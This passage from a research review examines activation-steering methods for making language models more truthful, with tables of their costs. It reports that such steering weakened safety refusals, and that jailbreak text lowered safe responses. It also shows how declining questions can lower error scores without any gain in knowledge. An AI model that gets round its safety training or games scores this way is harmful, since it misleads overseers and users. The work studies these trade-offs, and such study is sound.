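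Several results fit this explanation. As Li, Patel and colleagues increased ITI's strength, LLaMA-7B became more truthful but gave more "I have no comment" replies. On HaluEval, ITI reduced the share of Llama 3's answers that were informative from about 92% to 63%, and the share that were true from 36.7% to 25.8%. Caution alone would normally make a model less informative without making it less truthful, so ITI must have disrupted something else too.

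Test format may also affect how much ITI helps. ITI raised LLaMA-7B's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU from 35.7% to 40.2%. The researchers suggest that this gain was larger than the one on TriviaQA because MMLU's questions and answers resemble TruthfulQA's. If so, the direction may encode more than truth, since TriviaQA also asks for facts.

ITI improved most categories of TruthfulQA, from history to conspiracy theories, so its direction isn't specific to one subject. But there may be several truth-related directions. In LLaMA-7B, a second probe direction at right angles to the first also separated true from false answers better than chance. In TruthFlow's analysis of Llama 2 7B, the corrections for individual questions often pointed away from the average correction. DynaSteer's probes were right about 69% of the time when all reasoning was pooled, and about 78% after clustering. If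 truth is represented differently for different kinds of question, one average direction will help with some and harm others.

Questions with surprising but true answers could show whether a direction tracks truth or caution. If someone asks whether octopuses have three hearts, a push towards scepticism should make the model more likely to say no, while a push towards truth should make it more likely to say yes. Huang also recommends testing a direction on paraphrases and on matched statements with reversed labels. A direction that depended on wording would probably fail when the same fact was phrased differently.

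Sparse Concept Anchoring sets a direction before training, so there is no need to search for one. Small transformers learned to solve colour-mixing equations. An extra training term pulled the hidden states for equations labelled "red" towards a chosen axis, and another pushed states in general away from it. The states for red moved to the axis, those for similar colours lay partly along it, and accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of ordinary models. Only about 0.12% of the training lines had a label.

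The experiment shows that training can place a concept in a chosen direction, but it involved no factual questions. Truth would be harder to place than red, because whether a sentence is true depends on the world as well as on its words. If the sentences labelled true were also more cautious or more formal, the model might learn to place caution or formality in the chosen direction.

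## What do these interventions cost in answer quality?

Most of these interventions make the model worse at something, often something that the main benchmark doesn't measure. In different studies, steered models followed irrelevant passages, complied with harmful requests, described pictures less fully or became much worse at arithmetic. The size of the loss depends heavily on how strong the edit is. Some of the gains are also smaller than they look, because a model can make fewer errors just by making fewer statements.

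### How a score can rise without better knowledge

Huang separates three quantities. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers. Selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. Joint error is the share of all the questions asked, including those the model declined, that received a wrong answer:

joint error = coverage × selective error

The table shows how four versions of a model might do on 1,000 questions:

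| Version | Answered | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective error | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 630 | 270 | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Declines more, at random | 600 | 420 | 180 | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Declines more when likely to be wrong | 600 | 480 | 120 | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Knows more | 900 | 720 | 180 | 90% | 20% | 18% |

Declining questions at random cuts joint error as much as learning new facts does, and declining selectively cuts selective error as much as learning does. Neither measure therefore shows which model knows more unless coverage is also reported. CoCoA's result on Qwen 2.5 14B resembles the second row, since joint error fell from 31% to 25.5% while selective error stayed at about 40%. Selective declining can still be worthwhile where wrong answers do serious harm, but it gives the user 150 fewer right answers.

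The same thing happens within long answers. If a model cuts an answer from 20 claims, 16 of them true, to 10 claims, 9 of them true, its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but the reader loses seven true claims.

In *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) switched off 15% of the attention heads in every layer of LLaVA-7B and examined its image descriptions. Switching off the heads that attended most to the picture roughly doubled the rate of invented objects. Switching off the heads that attended least to it reduced that rate considerably, but also made the descriptions shorter and lowered their F1 score. F1 normally balances the share of mentioned objects that are real against the share of real objects mentioned, so the shorter descriptions probably left out real objects as well as invented ones.

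Shortening descriptions can by itself greatly improve one common measure, the share of descriptions with at least one invented object. If each object mentioned has an independent 5% chance of being invented, 40% of descriptions that mention ten objects will include an invented one, compared with 26% of those that mention six. To rule out length as the explanation, a study would have to compare descriptions of similar length, or count the real objects lost along with the invented ones removed.

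### Repairs and harms

A change in average accuracy is the difference between two numbers, and it helps to know both:

repair rate = wrong answers that became right / all answers that started wrong

harm rate = right answers that became wrong / all answers that started right

Consider two interventions on 1,000 questions, of which the unedited model gets 600 right:

| Intervention | Repaired | Spoiled | Repair rate | Harm rate | Accuracy |
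|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 400 | 40 of 600 | 15% | 6.7% | 60% → 62% |
| B | 25 of 400 | 5 of 600 | 6.3% | 0.8% | 60% → 62% |

A and B both gain two points, a net 20 answers, but B's gain is better supported because fewer of its answers switched between right and wrong. The standard error of the net change is roughly the square root of the number of switched answers, so it is about 10 answers for A and 5.5 for B.

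The two would also diverge on a model with a different starting accuracy. With a for that accuracy:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × repair rate − a × harm rate

If the rates stayed the same, A would gain 8.5 points and B 4.1 on a model that starts at 30%. On a model that starts at 90%, A would lose 4.5 points and B about 0.1, because the model has few errors to repair and many right answers to spoil. In practice the rates will differ between models, but starting accuracy may partly explain why ITI helped the weak LLaMA-7B and then lowered the scores of several later models.

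Huang proposes using these two rates to test whether steadier hidden states improve answers. The test would work as follows:

1. Researchers use separate data to fix in advance what counts as a deviation in the middle layers.
2. They run the model unedited and select the prompts on which its hidden states deviate. In some of these runs the model recovers and answers correctly, and in others it answers wrongly.
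3. They run the same prompts with the edit, keeping the evidence, the decoding rule and the answer key the same.
4. They measure the repair rate among the runs that ended wrong and the harm rate among the runs that recovered.

Huang proposes this test but reports no results from it. It would be a good test of DeLask, which can weaken a correction as easily as an error. An edit could bring every layer closer to the reference and still turn recoveries into mistakes. Because the test selects only prompts where the states deviate, researchers would also need to measure the harm rate on the other prompts, which could well be the majority.

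### Following the wrong passage

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested whether steering a model towards its prompt also makes it follow text it should ignore. They compared five steering methods on four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They derived each edit from 256 NQ-Swap questions with altered passages. To preserve the model's ability to answer from memory, they included examples with no passage, where the model should give the original answer.

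They then tested the steered models with an altered passage, with no passage, and with a distractor, which is a passage on a similar topic that doesn't answer the question. For a question about who won the NCAA basketball championship in 1994, the distractor named the winner in 1996. These are the results for the simplest method, which adds the difference between two average states:

| Model | Altered passage: gave its answer | No passage: gave original answer | Distractor: gave original answer |
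|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% → 52% | 49% → 48% | 46% → 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55% → 80% | 42% → 40% | 25% → 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52% → 62% | 32% → 27% | 22% → 4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55% → 69% | 18% → 20% | 14% → 1% |

All five methods lowered accuracy by 10 to 25 percentage points when the model was given a distractor passage. Without a passage, accuracy never fell by more than 7 points, so anyone who tested only without one would have concluded that the methods didn't harm the model's memory. The scores count exact matches, so different wording could explain part of the drop, but it would probably have lowered the no-passage scores too.

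Goyal and Daumé count the first column as a success because they were testing faithfulness, but as always with NQ-Swap, the same result also means more false answers. The experiment doesn't include relevant, correct passages, where steering towards the prompt should help most.

The edits left general abilities mostly intact. The main exception was a vector trained directly to produce the desired answers, which cut Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score from 55% to 28%. The researchers probably limited the damage by choosing each edit's strength to balance the new behaviour against the one they wanted to protect, and by editing only one layer and position.

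### Truthfulness and refusals of harmful requests

Steering towards truth can also weaken a model's safety training. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found that ITI and TruthX both made Llama 3 8B comply with more harmful requests. To study the effect at different strengths, they trained a small addition to the model's weights to give wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. This gave them a single "hallucination" direction, and they pushed the model the opposite way:

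| Strength of push | TruthfulQA accuracy | Harmful responses, AdvBench | Harmful responses, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Up to a strength of 2, the push neither helped nor hurt much. Every gain of more than about a point came with a collapse in refusals. The comparison doesn't include a random push of the same size, so it can't rule out that any strong push would break the safety training. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret, because the unsteered model scores only 14.4% here, while the same paper gives the base model 34.8% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

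Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the trade-off between factual recall and safety to attention heads that affect both. They switched heads off one at a time and measured how the probabilities of right and wrong answers changed. Some of the heads that supported wrong answers also supported refusals, and when they suppressed 20 of these shared heads, the model complied with more harmful requests. This confirms that the heads matter for refusal, but it doesn't prove that a model must become less safe to recall facts better.

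They also tried to protect refusals during fine-tuning. They identified directions associated with refusal and removed the part of each training update that lay along them:

protected update = update − part of the update within the refusal directions

After fine-tuning on commonsense questions, the protected Llama 3 8B gave harmful responses to 0.6% of AdvBench requests, compared with 2.9% after ordinary low-rank fine-tuning. However, its average task accuracy was about 1.3 points lower. The method protects a model while it learns another task, so it is unclear whether the same constraint would make truthfulness steering safe.

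A loss of safety may also go unnoticed if models are tested only on ordinary prompts. Goyal and Daumé steered models to stop refusing harmless requests, and the models still refused most plainly harmful ones. But when the researchers added jailbreak text, which is written to get around safety training, the share of safe responses from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 55% to between 25% and 36%, depending on the method.

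### How strong can the push be?

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) first set a limit on the damage to answer quality, then looked for the strongest useful steering within that limit. Raj used Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which adds the average difference between hidden states for two opposite kinds of answer. The study covered 56 cases, with seven behaviours, including hallucination and flattery, steered in both directions in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

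For each case, Raj chose the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy on any of three general benchmarks by more than a set budget. Raj then fixed that strength and tested it on new questions:

| Loss allowed | Cases where some steering was allowed | Cases that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

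To pass, an edit had to change the behaviour and lose no more than 1 point of accuracy elsewhere. The steering effect held up well, and most failures came from lost accuracy. Raj acknowledges that the 1-point limit may be too strict for the test, because the lower end of an edit's confidence interval must fall within it. An edit that changed 5% of the results on 1,500 questions but did no net harm would still fail, because that lower end would be about −1.1 points.

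Staying within the 3-point budget on the three benchmarks didn't protect other abilities. GSM8K scores fell by an average of 10.2 points, though Raj used only 64 GSM8K questions, so the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. The steered models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, and this decline grew with the size of the push relative to the hidden state (rank correlation 0.82).

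When Raj applied the hallucination vectors to two-choice TruthfulQA questions, results moved in the intended direction in seven of eight conditions. In free text, however, even steering meant to reduce hallucination raised it slightly. An AI judge rated hallucination at 1.86 out of 4 without steering and at about 2.08 with steering in either direction. This test used only 24 prompts per model, and nobody checked the judge's ratings against human ones. Even so, it is a reason to doubt that multiple-choice gains, such as those reported for DeLask, would appear in written answers.

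### Attempts to limit the damage

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, trace some of the damage to attention. They studied steering that changes a head's query vector, and with it the head's attention weights. Adding a vector r to the query, with strength λ, changes the score of token j by:

change in score = λ × (r · key of token j) / √(length of the key)

In tests on prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention. Steering often moved attention away from these important tokens. In one maths problem, a steered model wrote that the price of a pizza was missing, although it was in the prompt.

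This kind of steering works only through attention, so blocking every change in attention would also block the steering. Luo and colleagues tried a milder restriction and found that it removed most of the steering effect. Their method, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), blocks only changes that move attention from important tokens to unimportant ones. It finds the main directions in which the keys of the two groups differ and removes those directions from r, in the 20% of heads most at risk.

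Suppose there are only two tokens, and the important one scores 2 points more than the unimportant one, so they get 88% and 12% of the attention. Their keys differ by (2, 0), and r is (−1, 1). If we ignore the scaling, r lowers the important token's lead by 2 points, so each token gets 50%. SKOP changes the first number in r to 0, which restores the 88% share. The resulting vector, (0, 1), can still shift attention between two important tokens whose keys differ in the second number.

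The results on Llama 3.1 8B show how much there was to protect:

| Method | TruthfulQA, joint score | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 75.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 |
| ITI | 66.8 | 20.6 | 29.1 | 45.2 |
| CAA | 76.8 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 27.5 |
| Query steering | 66.1 | 22.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 |
| Query steering with SKOP | 65.9 | 66.6 | 65.0 | 65.2 |

SKOP kept almost all of the gain from query steering and avoided most of the loss, though GSM8K still fell by nearly 9 points. The losses for the other methods are close to a worst case because Luo and colleagues chose the strength that gave the best steering score, regardless of its effect on other tasks, and applied head-based methods such as ITI to every head instead of a selected few. The three right-hand columns also average over four steering targets, only one of which was truthfulness. Raj found much smaller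 losses with CAA by setting a limit on them in advance.

SKOP's protection weakened in long prompts. In a test where the model had to find a fact in a text of 16,000 tokens while following a formatting instruction, accuracy was 98% without steering, 73% with query steering and 88% with SKOP.

Some of the damage may come from directions that many decisions share. Shao and colleagues looked for these in *DecodeShare* (2026) by removing shared directions while a model generated text. According to Huang, removing such a set of directions can impair several tasks, but this need not predict the effect of a small push along them. In Raj's data, when two steering directions were similar, pushing along one tended to shift the other behaviour the same way, but the degree of similarity was almost unrelated to the size of the shift (rank correlation 0.04). The behaviour itself therefore needs testing,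 even when an edit is at right angles to a protected direction.

### Larger and newer models

None of these studies of side effects tested a 2026 frontier model. Their main experiments used open models with at most about 9 billion parameters, and Raj warns that the results may not hold for larger ones. Outside researchers can't steer closed models, and Goyal and Daumé consider prompting the most practical alternative for those. Anthropic edited internal features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it was studying why the model declines some questions.

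With a stronger model, an edit would also have to spoil fewer right answers to avoid lowering accuracy. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly, an edit that spoils 1% of the right answers has to correct 19% of the wrong ones to keep accuracy at 95%.
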